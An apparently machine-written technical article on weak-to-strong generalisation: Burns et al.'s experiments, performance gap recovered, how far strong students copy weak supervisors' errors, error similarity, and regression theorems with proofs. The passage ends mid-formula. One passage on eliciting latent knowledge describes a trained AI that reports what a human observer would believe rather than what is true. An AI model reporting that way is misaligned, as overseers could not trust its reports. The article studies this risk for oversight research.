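# Weak-to-strong generalisation: how to stop a strong student from copying its weak supervisor's mistakes

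## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable machine learning model is trained on a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than that model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the phenomenon and introduced the experiment that most later work repeats. The experiment uses language models, which are neural networks pretrained to predict text across a very large collection of documents and then finetuned, or trained more briefly, on examples of a particular task. The less capable model is called the *weak supervisor*, the more capable one is the *strong student*, and the supervisor's outputs are the *weak labels*. Some of these labels are wrong, so the student could learn to do the task correctly, or it could learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including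 the mistakes.

The motive for this research came from how companies train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This depends on the raters being able to tell good responses from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and so would be giving flawed labels to a more capable system.

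In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model, so researchers could not directly test how well humans would supervise one. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), asks instead whether small models can supervise larger ones. The small model stands in for the human and the large model for the superhuman system. This setup is useful because the experimenters have the correct answers, which they can hide from the student and later use to grade it.

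Nobody would have such an answer key for a task that people cannot judge. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, described how developers would eventually use weak-to-strong generalisation in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). They would train a large model on questions that people can answer, though with some errors, and hope that it extends the concept of truth to questions that people cannot answer. Leike called this a "leap of faith on generalization" and did not much like it.

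### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues turned each of the study's 22 language datasets into yes-or-no problems. In SciQ, a collection of science questions, the model receives a question with a candidate answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers split the data in half and kept items that share a question in the same half, so that the supervisor would not label questions it had been trained on.

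The researchers finetuned a small pretrained model on the first half of the data, using the true labels. They then used this model as the weak supervisor and recorded its predictions on the second half. Next, they finetuned a large pretrained model on the second half, using those predictions as labels. As a control, they finetuned a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. The control's accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do on this task with correct labels. They evaluated all three models on the same test, scoring them against the true answers.

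The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The team could therefore pair supervisors and students with very different gaps in compute between them.

*Naive finetuning* trains the student to match the weak labels, with no added loss term, filter or stopping rule to keep it from copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues made one small exception on the language tasks, where they decided when to stop training by checking how well the student matched a held-out set of weak labels. This check requires no true labels.

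### What matching a label means

For a yes-or-no question, the supervisor usually outputs a *soft label*, which is a pair of probabilities such as 0.7 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect". A hard label records only the more probable class.

Training needs a number, the loss, that measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the label. Write *w* for the weak label and *s* for the student's prediction, each a list of probabilities over the classes *i*. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

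$$\mathrm{CE}(w,s) = -\sum_i w_i \log s_i$$

Two related quantities come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is not symmetric, so the order matters:

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

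The training loss is the average of a per-example measure, such as cross-entropy or forward KL, over all the examples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, point out that cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the weak label, which measures the label's uncertainty. Training the student doesn't change the weak label, so this entropy is constant, and minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising forward KL.

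Suppose the weak label gives 0.7 to "correct", the student gives 0.9, and the answer is correct. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is about 0.76, of which 0.61 is the label's entropy and 0.15 is forward KL. Reverse KL is about 0.12. If the student gave 0.7 instead, both divergences would be zero and the cross-entropy would be at its minimum of 0.61. The student at 0.9 is closer to the truth but has a higher loss, so training pulls it back towards 0.7. Reverse KL has the same minimum but penalises departures from it differently.

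Soft labels were used earlier in knowledge distillation, where a strong teacher trains a smaller student. Yao and colleagues give the example of a good teacher that, shown a picture of a cat, assigns more probability to "tiger" than to "dog". The student learns from these smaller probabilities which classes resemble each other. When the teacher is the weaker model, they may be mostly noise, so a loss that makes the student reproduce all of them is harder to justify.

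### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

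In a side experiment on image classification, the more accurate of two students had the lower PGR. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. The stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. It improved more on AlexNet's accuracy than the first student did, but it had a larger gap to recover.

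PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling have similar scores. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 71%, a student at 69% has a PGR of minus 100%, though it is only one point worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them.

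Negative values can also reflect real failure. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

PGR also doesn't show which answers changed. If a supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and its student gets 30 wrong, the student may have corrected 10 of the supervisor's errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 30 and made 20 new ones. PGR is the same in both cases, though the student differs from its supervisor on 10 questions in the first case and 50 in the second.

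### Copying the labeller or drawing out knowledge

It isn't obvious why a student would ever outperform the model that labelled its data, since its loss is lowest when it reproduces the labels exactly, including the errors. A student that did this on every question would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Burns and colleagues accept that naive finetuning should produce this result given unlimited training data.

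*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described the same danger two years earlier. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and is trained to report whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who watched camera footage. Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers from the system's own information about the room, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers when the people are right, but when a person has mislabelled an example, the simulator reproduces the mistake. It therefore fits the training data better, so training favours it.

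Pretraining gives some reason to expect a strong student to do better than its weak supervisor. A large model that can write complicated code probably already encodes a lot about whether a piece of code does what its user asked for. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the things the model can already compute is wanted, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. The supervisor's errors, however, may match nothing the student learned in pretraining. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 forum essay that shares the OpenAI paper's title, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

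EleutherAI's researchers make the same point in terms of evidence and prior belief. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the true task, but pretraining has given the student a strong prior in favour of the true task. More data, or a student better able to represent the supervisor's errors, makes copying more likely. On this account, the student improves on its supervisor only while it remains somewhat bad at predicting the weak labels, which is what it is trained to do.

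Most methods in the field follow a principle stated by Burns and colleagues, that a student should learn what its supervisor was trying to do without learning the supervisor's errors. In practice, this means fitting the weak labels less closely than naive finetuning would, in the hope that what the student doesn't learn is mostly error. The principle assumes that the supervisor was aiming at something its labels express imperfectly. This is clearly true for science questions, but less clear for a preference between two replies. There, the person's judgement may itself be the standard, and a student that departs from it may be substituting different values.

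The experiment may also understate how much of a problem copying will be when the supervisors are human. Pretraining on human writing makes models good at predicting what people will say, but the students here had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues list this among the ways their set-up could make the results look too good.

### What naive finetuning achieved in 2023

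Burns and colleagues tried naive finetuning on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, with classes balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The data for this task came from OpenAI's training of ChatGPT.

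| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even across very large gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. The margin varied widely, even within the language tasks, where the median PGR was only about 25% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. Reward modelling gave the poorest results, and it is the task closest to the intended use, since RLHF trains assistants against a reward model. The team concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

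Another possible weakness of the language results is that the students were pretrained on a great deal of human text, very likely including questions much like those in the tests, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. In the AlexNet experiment, the students were pretrained on images alone, with no class labels until they were trained on the weak ones, and they still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. The experiment had only one supervisor and two students, but it is evidence against the view that exposure to human answers explains the whole effect.

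EleutherAI later found the same effect in open models. It used a supervisor with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with eight billion, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets it kept. Its standard recipe included an extra loss term that rewards confidence, so it did not test naive finetuning alone.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built harder tests from chat preferences, mathematics and code. Most of the existing methods they tried recovered only about 20% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods on the chat data and recovered 23%. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%.

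The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against true labels. Someone supervising a superhuman system would not have that help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method carried over to other data, with a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the base model was too weak, since they had tried only one simple way of asking it which reply was better.

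## How much the student copies the supervisor's mistakes

PGR doesn't show which answers the student changed, so Burns and colleagues also measured *agreement*, the share of test inputs on which the student and the supervisor predict the same class. This includes both inputs that the supervisor labels correctly, where the student should follow it, and inputs that it labels incorrectly, where agreeing means repeating a mistake.

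### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a task has two classes and the supervisor is right on a share *a* of the inputs. Let *c* be the share of all inputs on which the student departs from a wrong label, and *n* the share on which it departs from a right one. With only two classes, departing from a wrong label means giving the right answer, so *c* counts corrected errors and *n* counts new ones. The student is right wherever it keeps a right label (a share *a* − *n*) and wherever it corrects a wrong one (a share *c*). Its accuracy *s* is therefore

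$$s = a + c - n$$

Total disagreement is *c* + *n*. The student beats its supervisor only if *c* is larger than *n*, so more than half of its disagreements have to be on cases the supervisor got wrong.

Take a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student that disagrees with it on 20 inputs in every 100:

| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Errors corrected | New errors | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
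| All on wrong labels | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| At random | 6 | 14 | 62% |
| All on right labels | 0 | 20 | 50% |

If the student disagrees at random, only 30% of its disagreements fall on wrong labels, because only 30% of the labels are wrong, and it ends up 8 points below its supervisor. Loosening the student's fit to the labels is therefore harmful unless something directs its disagreements towards the supervisor's errors. The more accurate the supervisor, the fewer labels the student can usefully disagree with. A supervisor with 95% accuracy makes 5 errors per 100 inputs, so a student that disagrees with it on more than 10 is bound to do worse.

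With more than two classes, a student can replace one wrong answer with another, so *c* counts only the changes that give the right answer. Two models almost never make identical numerical predictions, so for these *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) measures the size of the disagreement instead and calls it misfit.

Comparing two sets of predictions gives the total disagreement, but splitting it into *c* and *n* requires the true answers, which a person supervising a more capable system would not have. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for numerical prediction with linear students. In their example, the true task could be either of two candidates, and the inputs, the weak labels and every student trained on them are the same in both cases. Learning from one supervisor raises the squared error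 by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other, and a developer could not tell which had happened from any amount of unlabelled data.

### Larger students repeat fewer errors

The students that Burns and colleagues trained with naive finetuning consistently agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably above the supervisor's own accuracy. They saw this on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, at every model size. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on exactly 70% of questions. If it agrees on 80%, it must be repeating the supervisor's errors on at least 10 questions in every 100.

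A student's accuracy can also be higher than its agreement with the supervisor. In the notation above, agreement is (*a* − *n*) + (1 − *a* − *c*), and subtracting this from the student's accuracy *s* leaves 2*c* − (1 − *a*). So accuracy is higher than agreement exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues report accuracy above agreement in a few settings, after adding a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions.

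Larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on the inputs that the supervisor got wrong. The researchers had not expected this, because a larger network has more capacity to represent the supervisor's errors and its training rewards it for doing so. The trend persisted when they measured agreement using cross-entropy instead of the predicted class. Overall agreement also fell as the student grew on chess and reward modelling.

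They suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. This is plausible, but measuring how often the student agrees with the supervisor's errors can't establish it. In a two-class task, a student disagrees with a wrong label exactly when it gets the question right, so a larger student that knows more of the answers will agree with fewer of the errors, whether or not it would find them hard to learn.

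Agreement also includes coincidences, since the student might have made some of the same errors without a supervisor. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three separately trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though neither learned from the other. The team also trained one student from a teacher and, as a control, another in the same way from an unrelated teacher. The control student often matched the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did.

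### Networks that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, including *self-distillation*, in which the teacher and student have the same architecture. The student can then represent the teacher's predictions exactly, so a mismatch between their predictions can't come from the student lacking capacity.

On a simple digit-recognition task, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the teacher labelled many extra, artificially generated images for the student. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so as more of these images brought its answers closer to the teacher's, it became less accurate.

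The student failed to match the teacher even on its training images. In a simplified version of the experiment with a smaller network, the two agreed on 79% of these images after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The team then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's trained weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the blend or less, the trained student still often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a solution that matched the teacher exactly existed, but ordinary training couldn't find it from a distant starting point.

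When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate than any one of them, matching the teacher more closely slightly improved the student. But closer matching didn't always help, even when the teacher was much better than the student. In another experiment with grouped teachers, students that learned from the teacher's own training images were more accurate than students that learned from fresh images, even though they matched the teacher less closely.

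*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared students with their teachers on individual examples. In more than 20 image and text settings, students systematically exaggerated their teacher's confidence. Most often, when the teacher gave its chosen class a low probability, the student gave that class an even lower one. In most of the text settings, the student was also more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident.

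They trace this to gradient descent, the procedure that lowers the loss by adjusting a network's weights in small steps. It learns the patterns along which the data varies most before it learns the others. In linear regression the effect has an exact form. If λ measures how much the data varies along some direction, a teacher trained for a time *T* learns a fraction of the pattern in that direction, and a student trained for a time *t* on the teacher's outputs learns a fraction of that fraction:

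$$\text{teacher: } 1-e^{-\lambda T} \qquad\qquad \text{student: } (1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

Suppose the teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student trained for the same time learns about 90% of the strong pattern but only 25% of the weak one. Fitting randomly wrong labels depends mostly on weak patterns, so the student picks up less of the noise than the teacher did.

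The researchers found signs of the same bias in small neural networks, then tested its effect on CIFAR-100 with some labels deliberately made wrong. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student was also 3% more accurate than a teacher with the same design.

The same bias can harm the student. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher until it fitted every training image and a second only until it fitted half of them. Distillation from the first teacher improved the student, but distillation from the second made it worse. Their explanation is that the second teacher had not finished learning some important pattern, and the student learned even less of it.

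Theories of weak-to-strong generalisation rely on similar limits to imitation. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher, that it has heavier regularisation (a constraint that keeps the learned function simple), or that its training stops before it has learned all of the teacher's errors. Each of these should remove scattered errors more easily than errors that follow a strong pattern. A small language model probably makes both kinds of error.

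### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested this directly by making artificial weak labels whose errors they could control. In the first experiment, the supervisors and the student were linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of a text while the model stays fixed. The representation is a long list of numbers, or features. Each supervisor could use only the first few features of each SciQ science question, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

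The student hardly improved on its supervisor when it was trained on the supervisor's labels. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, which means it had learned many of the supervisor's errors. The researchers then replaced the labels with true ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became far more accurate than these new labels when it was trained on them.

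Random errors are harmless here because nothing about a question predicts them. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the best possible prediction still gives the right answer a 70% probability on every question, so choosing the more probable answer is always correct. With enough data, a student able to represent the task could approach perfect accuracy while agreeing with its labels only 70% of the time.

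A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, having filtered out the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

The second experiment returned to finetuning on the language datasets. For each dataset, the researchers started from the true labels and flipped just enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They did this in five ways, flipping the labels of:

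- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, and between them and the real weak labels, although all had the same accuracy. The student learned the rule quickly when the errors fell on the longest examples, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. With labels from a real weak model, it tended to improve at first and then get worse as it began to learn that model's errors.

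Li and Cai's theory gives a reason to expect such differences. For squared loss and a linear student, they show that the student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases that differ only in how much of that error the student can represent. The student's error is 3 when it can represent the smaller part and 6 when it can represent the larger part. Choosing a supervisor by accuracy alone could therefore produce a worse student.

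In their last and most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by reading off one word.

| Training method | Usual PGR | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 20% | 0.2% |
| With the added confidence loss | about 80% | 4.6% on average, varying widely by task |

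These students came from the same family of strong pretrained models and presumably knew as much about the questions as before, but almost none of that knowledge affected their answers once they had a simpler way to fit the labels.

A model pretrained on human writing may be able to predict a human rater's verdict almost as easily as if the verdict were printed next to the question. The tendency of larger students to copy fewer errors could therefore weaken or reverse when the supervisors are human.

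### Whether less similar models make better pairs

If a supervisor and a student tend to make the same mistakes, the student has few corrections to offer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the similarity of two models before training predicts how much the student will gain. Raw agreement would be a poor measure for this, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA (for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for accuracy:

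$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, or the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is what two models with unrelated errors would reach. For two classes it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

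where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Take two models that are always fully confident, one with 70% accuracy and the other with 80%. If their errors were unrelated they would agree on 62% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.18 divided by 0.38, or about 0.47. A value of zero means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less. On questions with several options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

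The team paired each of four weak models (roughly one to three billion parameters) with each of three strong ones (seven to nine billion), and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study, using the confidence loss. Gains were larger where the two models had been less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy between supervisor and student explained part of this. After the team controlled for those differences, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which accounts for about an eighth of the remaining variation.

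Low similarity does predict gain, but this supports mixing different models less strongly than it first appears to. Goel and colleagues measured gain from the student's starting accuracy, not the supervisor's accuracy. On average, the student started at 75.1%, the supervisor scored 79.2% and the trained student reached 82.5%, so more than half of the student's gain only brought it level with its supervisor. Similarity also depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the result is more useful for predicting which tasks will go well than for choosing a supervisor. The researchers also left out three other weak models after finding that some students became less accurate when trained on those models' labels. In those cases the supervisor was less accurate than the student was at the start, and a study of when differences help would ideally have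 included them.

The study's breakdown of individual answers is more informative about copying. The researchers finetuned a separate copy of each strong model on true labels to measure what it could do without the supervisor. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and this reference model were right. The table gives the accuracy of the student trained on weak labels in each group, averaged over all pairs and tasks.

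| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | about 97% | 72% |
| Reference model wrong | 42% | about 12% |

These tasks have two classes, so each figure in the right-hand column is also the share of the supervisor's errors that the student corrected. Where the reference model answered correctly, the student repeated 28% of the supervisor's errors. Where the reference model was also wrong, the student repeated about 88%. The reference model made those same errors without seeing the supervisor's labels, so most of them probably came from the strong model itself. Counting every shared error as copied would therefore greatly overstate how much the student imitates the supervisor. The 12% that the student corrected in this group may also be due to chance, since retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about 11% of its predictions.

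The left-hand column contains the new errors. When the supervisor was right and the reference model was wrong, the student rejected the correct label 58% of the time. It tended to give the answer the strong model would have given anyway, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. Goel and colleagues conclude that the usual strong ceiling is too low. A student that kept every correct answer from either model would average 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for a strong model trained on true labels.

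The student agreed with its supervisor more often on the questions it had trained on. On those questions, it repeated 44% of the supervisor's errors that the reference model avoided, compared with 28% on new questions. Some of what it had learned about the supervisor's mistakes applied only to the training questions.

Goel and colleagues also asked whether models are becoming more alike. They took published answers from 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the correction for accuracy. The trend was steeper among models finetuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar finetuning data. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a small comparison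 with a different type of network suggested that changing the architecture might not reduce the similarity much.

If the trend continues, a strong model supervised by another AI model will more often share its supervisor's mistakes, and following the labels less closely won't correct errors the student would make anyway. The study doesn't show this directly, because it compared models of similar accuracy, not small supervisors with large students. It also included no human supervisors, and its models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, are well behind those of 2026.

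## Regression: the student gains at least as much as it disagrees

In a regression task, a model predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility or an essay's score. We can measure the student's disagreement with its supervisor by the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Charikar and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, a student that fits the weak labels as closely as it can will have a lower error than its supervisor, by at least the misfit. Disagreeing at random usually makes a student worse, but under these conditions, fitting the weak labels concentrates the disagreement on the supervisor's errors.

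### The theorem and its conditions

Write *f* for the true function, *w* for the supervisor's function and *s* for the student's. For any two functions *g* and *h*, let

$$d(g,h) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x)-h(x))^2\big]$$

be the squared difference between their predictions, averaged over the inputs *x*. Then *d*(*w*, *f*) is the supervisor's error, *d*(*s*, *f*) is the student's error and *d*(*s*, *w*) is the misfit.

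Training selects the student from a class of functions. In the setting that Charikar and colleagues had in mind, the strong model's pretrained network stays fixed and finetuning adjusts only a final layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. The class contains every function that some choice of final layer would produce. The theorem has three conditions:

- The student has the smallest misfit of any function in the class.
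- The class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.
- The class contains the true function (realizability).

Under these conditions,

$$d(s,f) \;\le\; d(w,f) - d(s,w)$$

so the gain, *d*(*w*, *f*) − *d*(*s*, *f*), is at least the misfit.

A linear final layer makes the class convex, because the average of two linear functions is linear. Realizability is a much stronger assumption, since it requires pretraining to have produced features from which some final layer could compute the right answer on every input.

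The supervisor can be any function. But if the student's class contains that function, the student will reproduce it exactly, and both the misfit and the gain will be zero. Under these conditions, a student can improve on its supervisor only if it cannot represent the weak labels exactly.

### The proof

The proof treats functions as points in space, with *d* as the squared distance between them. The student is the projection of *w* onto the class, meaning the point in the class closest to *w*.

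Draw a straight line from *s* to *f*. Both ends are in the class and the class is convex, so every point *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*) with *t* between 0 and 1 is in the class too. The squared distance from *w* to such a point is

$$d(s,w) \;-\; 2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)(f-s)\big] \;+\; t^2\, d(s,f)$$

This can't be smaller than *d*(*s*, *w*), because *s* is the closest point to *w*. Subtracting *d*(*s*, *w*) and dividing by *t* gives

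$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)(f-s)\big] \;\le\; t\,d(s,f)$$

for every positive *t* up to 1. As *t* shrinks towards zero, so does the right-hand side, and therefore the average on the left is zero or negative. In geometric terms, the directions from *s* to *w* and from *s* to *f* form an angle of at least 90 degrees.

Now write the supervisor's error as *w* − *f* = (*w* − *s*) + (*s* − *f*) and square it:

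$$d(w,f) = d(s,w) + d(s,f) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)(f-s)\big]$$

The last term, including its minus sign, is zero or positive, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, as the theorem states.

If the class contains all linear functions of the features, the line also continues past *s* in the other direction, so *t* can be negative. The average must then be zero, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

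### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are only two inputs. The true values are (1, 1), the weak labels are (2, 0.5), and the student has to give the same number for both inputs. The constant that best fits the labels is their average, 1.25.

The supervisor's error is (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625. The misfit is (0.75² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.5625. The student's error is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

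The supervisor was too high by 1 on one input and too low by 0.5 on the other. The student can only fit a constant, so it can't reproduce the difference between these two errors and inherits only their average, which is 0.25 too high.

Since more misfit went with more gain, it might seem that the student should move even further from the labels. The same example shows why this doesn't follow:

| Student's constant | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
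|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1.25 (best fit) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The constants 1.0 and 1.5 fit the labels equally badly, but 1.0 is exactly right and 1.5 is worse than the best fit. We can't tell from the labels which direction is right. The theorem doesn't apply to the student at 1.5, because it would require that student's error to be zero.

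### Leftover and induced misfit

The theorem is about *leftover* misfit, the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as its class allows. A developer can also create *induced* misfit by adding a penalty, stopping training early or rewarding the student for something other than matching the labels. The student is then no longer the closest point in its class to the labels, so the main step of the proof fails.

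Li and Cai give an even simpler case. The true value is 1, and the student is regularised so heavily that it always outputs half of its label. If the label is 1, which is perfect, the student outputs 0.5 and does worse than its supervisor. If the label is 2, the student outputs 1 because the shrinkage cancels the supervisor's error. The student's class contains every number, so it is convex and contains the truth, and only the condition about fitting the labels fails. Induced misfit can help, but any reason to expect this has to come from knowledge of the supervisor's errors or of the student.

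A large gain is also not a good goal in itself. Suppose the labels in the two-input example were (4, 0). The best constant would be 2, the supervisor's error 5, the misfit 4 and the student's error 1. The gain would be about seven times as large as before, but the student's error would be 16 times as large, because the supervisor was so much worse to begin with. Li and Cai prove a general version for several supervisors, showing that choosing the mixture of their labels that maximises the gain can produce a student arbitrarily worse than the best available one. Charikar and colleagues had asked how to find supervisors that produce large misfits, and this result is a reason for caution in looking for them.

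### Imperfect features and limited data

Real features rarely allow a perfect answer, and real students train on a limited number of labels. Charikar and colleagues therefore proved a second version. Let *ε* be the error of the best function in the class, *n* the number of weak labels, *C* a measure of how complex the class is, and *ŝ* the student that best fits those *n* labels. If all the predictions are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

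$$d(\hat s,f) \le d(w,f) - d(\hat s,w) + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\Big(\frac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right)$$

where *O*(·) means "at most a constant times" the quantity in brackets.

The term in *ε* comes from applying the projection argument to the best function in the class and then replacing that function with the true one. Square roots of errors obey the triangle inequality, and squaring to recover the errors leaves a cross term proportional to √*ε*. If the best function in the class has an error of 0.01, the added term is therefore proportional to 0.1.

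The other two terms come from the limited sample. With *n* labels, the student's misfit exceeds the smallest possible misfit by an amount of order 1/√*n*, which also limits its squared distance from the ideal student. Converting that squared distance into a difference in error takes another square root, so these terms shrink only as 1/∜*n*, and halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

The paper doesn't give values for the constants, so we can't use the bound to tell whether a particular student has gained anything. When realizability fails, the student can also do worse than its supervisor. In the two-input example, suppose the true values are instead (1.5, 0.5) and the weak labels are still (2, 0.5). The student still answers 1.25 and the misfit is still 0.5625. But the supervisor's error is now 0.125, while the student's is 0.3125 because much of what it failed to fit was the true difference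 between the two inputs.

For linear classes, Li and Cai replace the inequality with an equality. The gain is the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the truth that the student can't represent. In the modified example, these are 0.0625 and 0.25, so the gain is −0.1875. In both of Li and Cai's cases that look identical without true labels, the misfit is 1, but the student gets worse in one and better in the other.

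Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both convexity and realizability by averaging over many possible training runs. Their inequality has the same form, but with an explicit extra term. For squared loss it is

$$2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(f-s)^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big(s-\bar w\big)^2}$$

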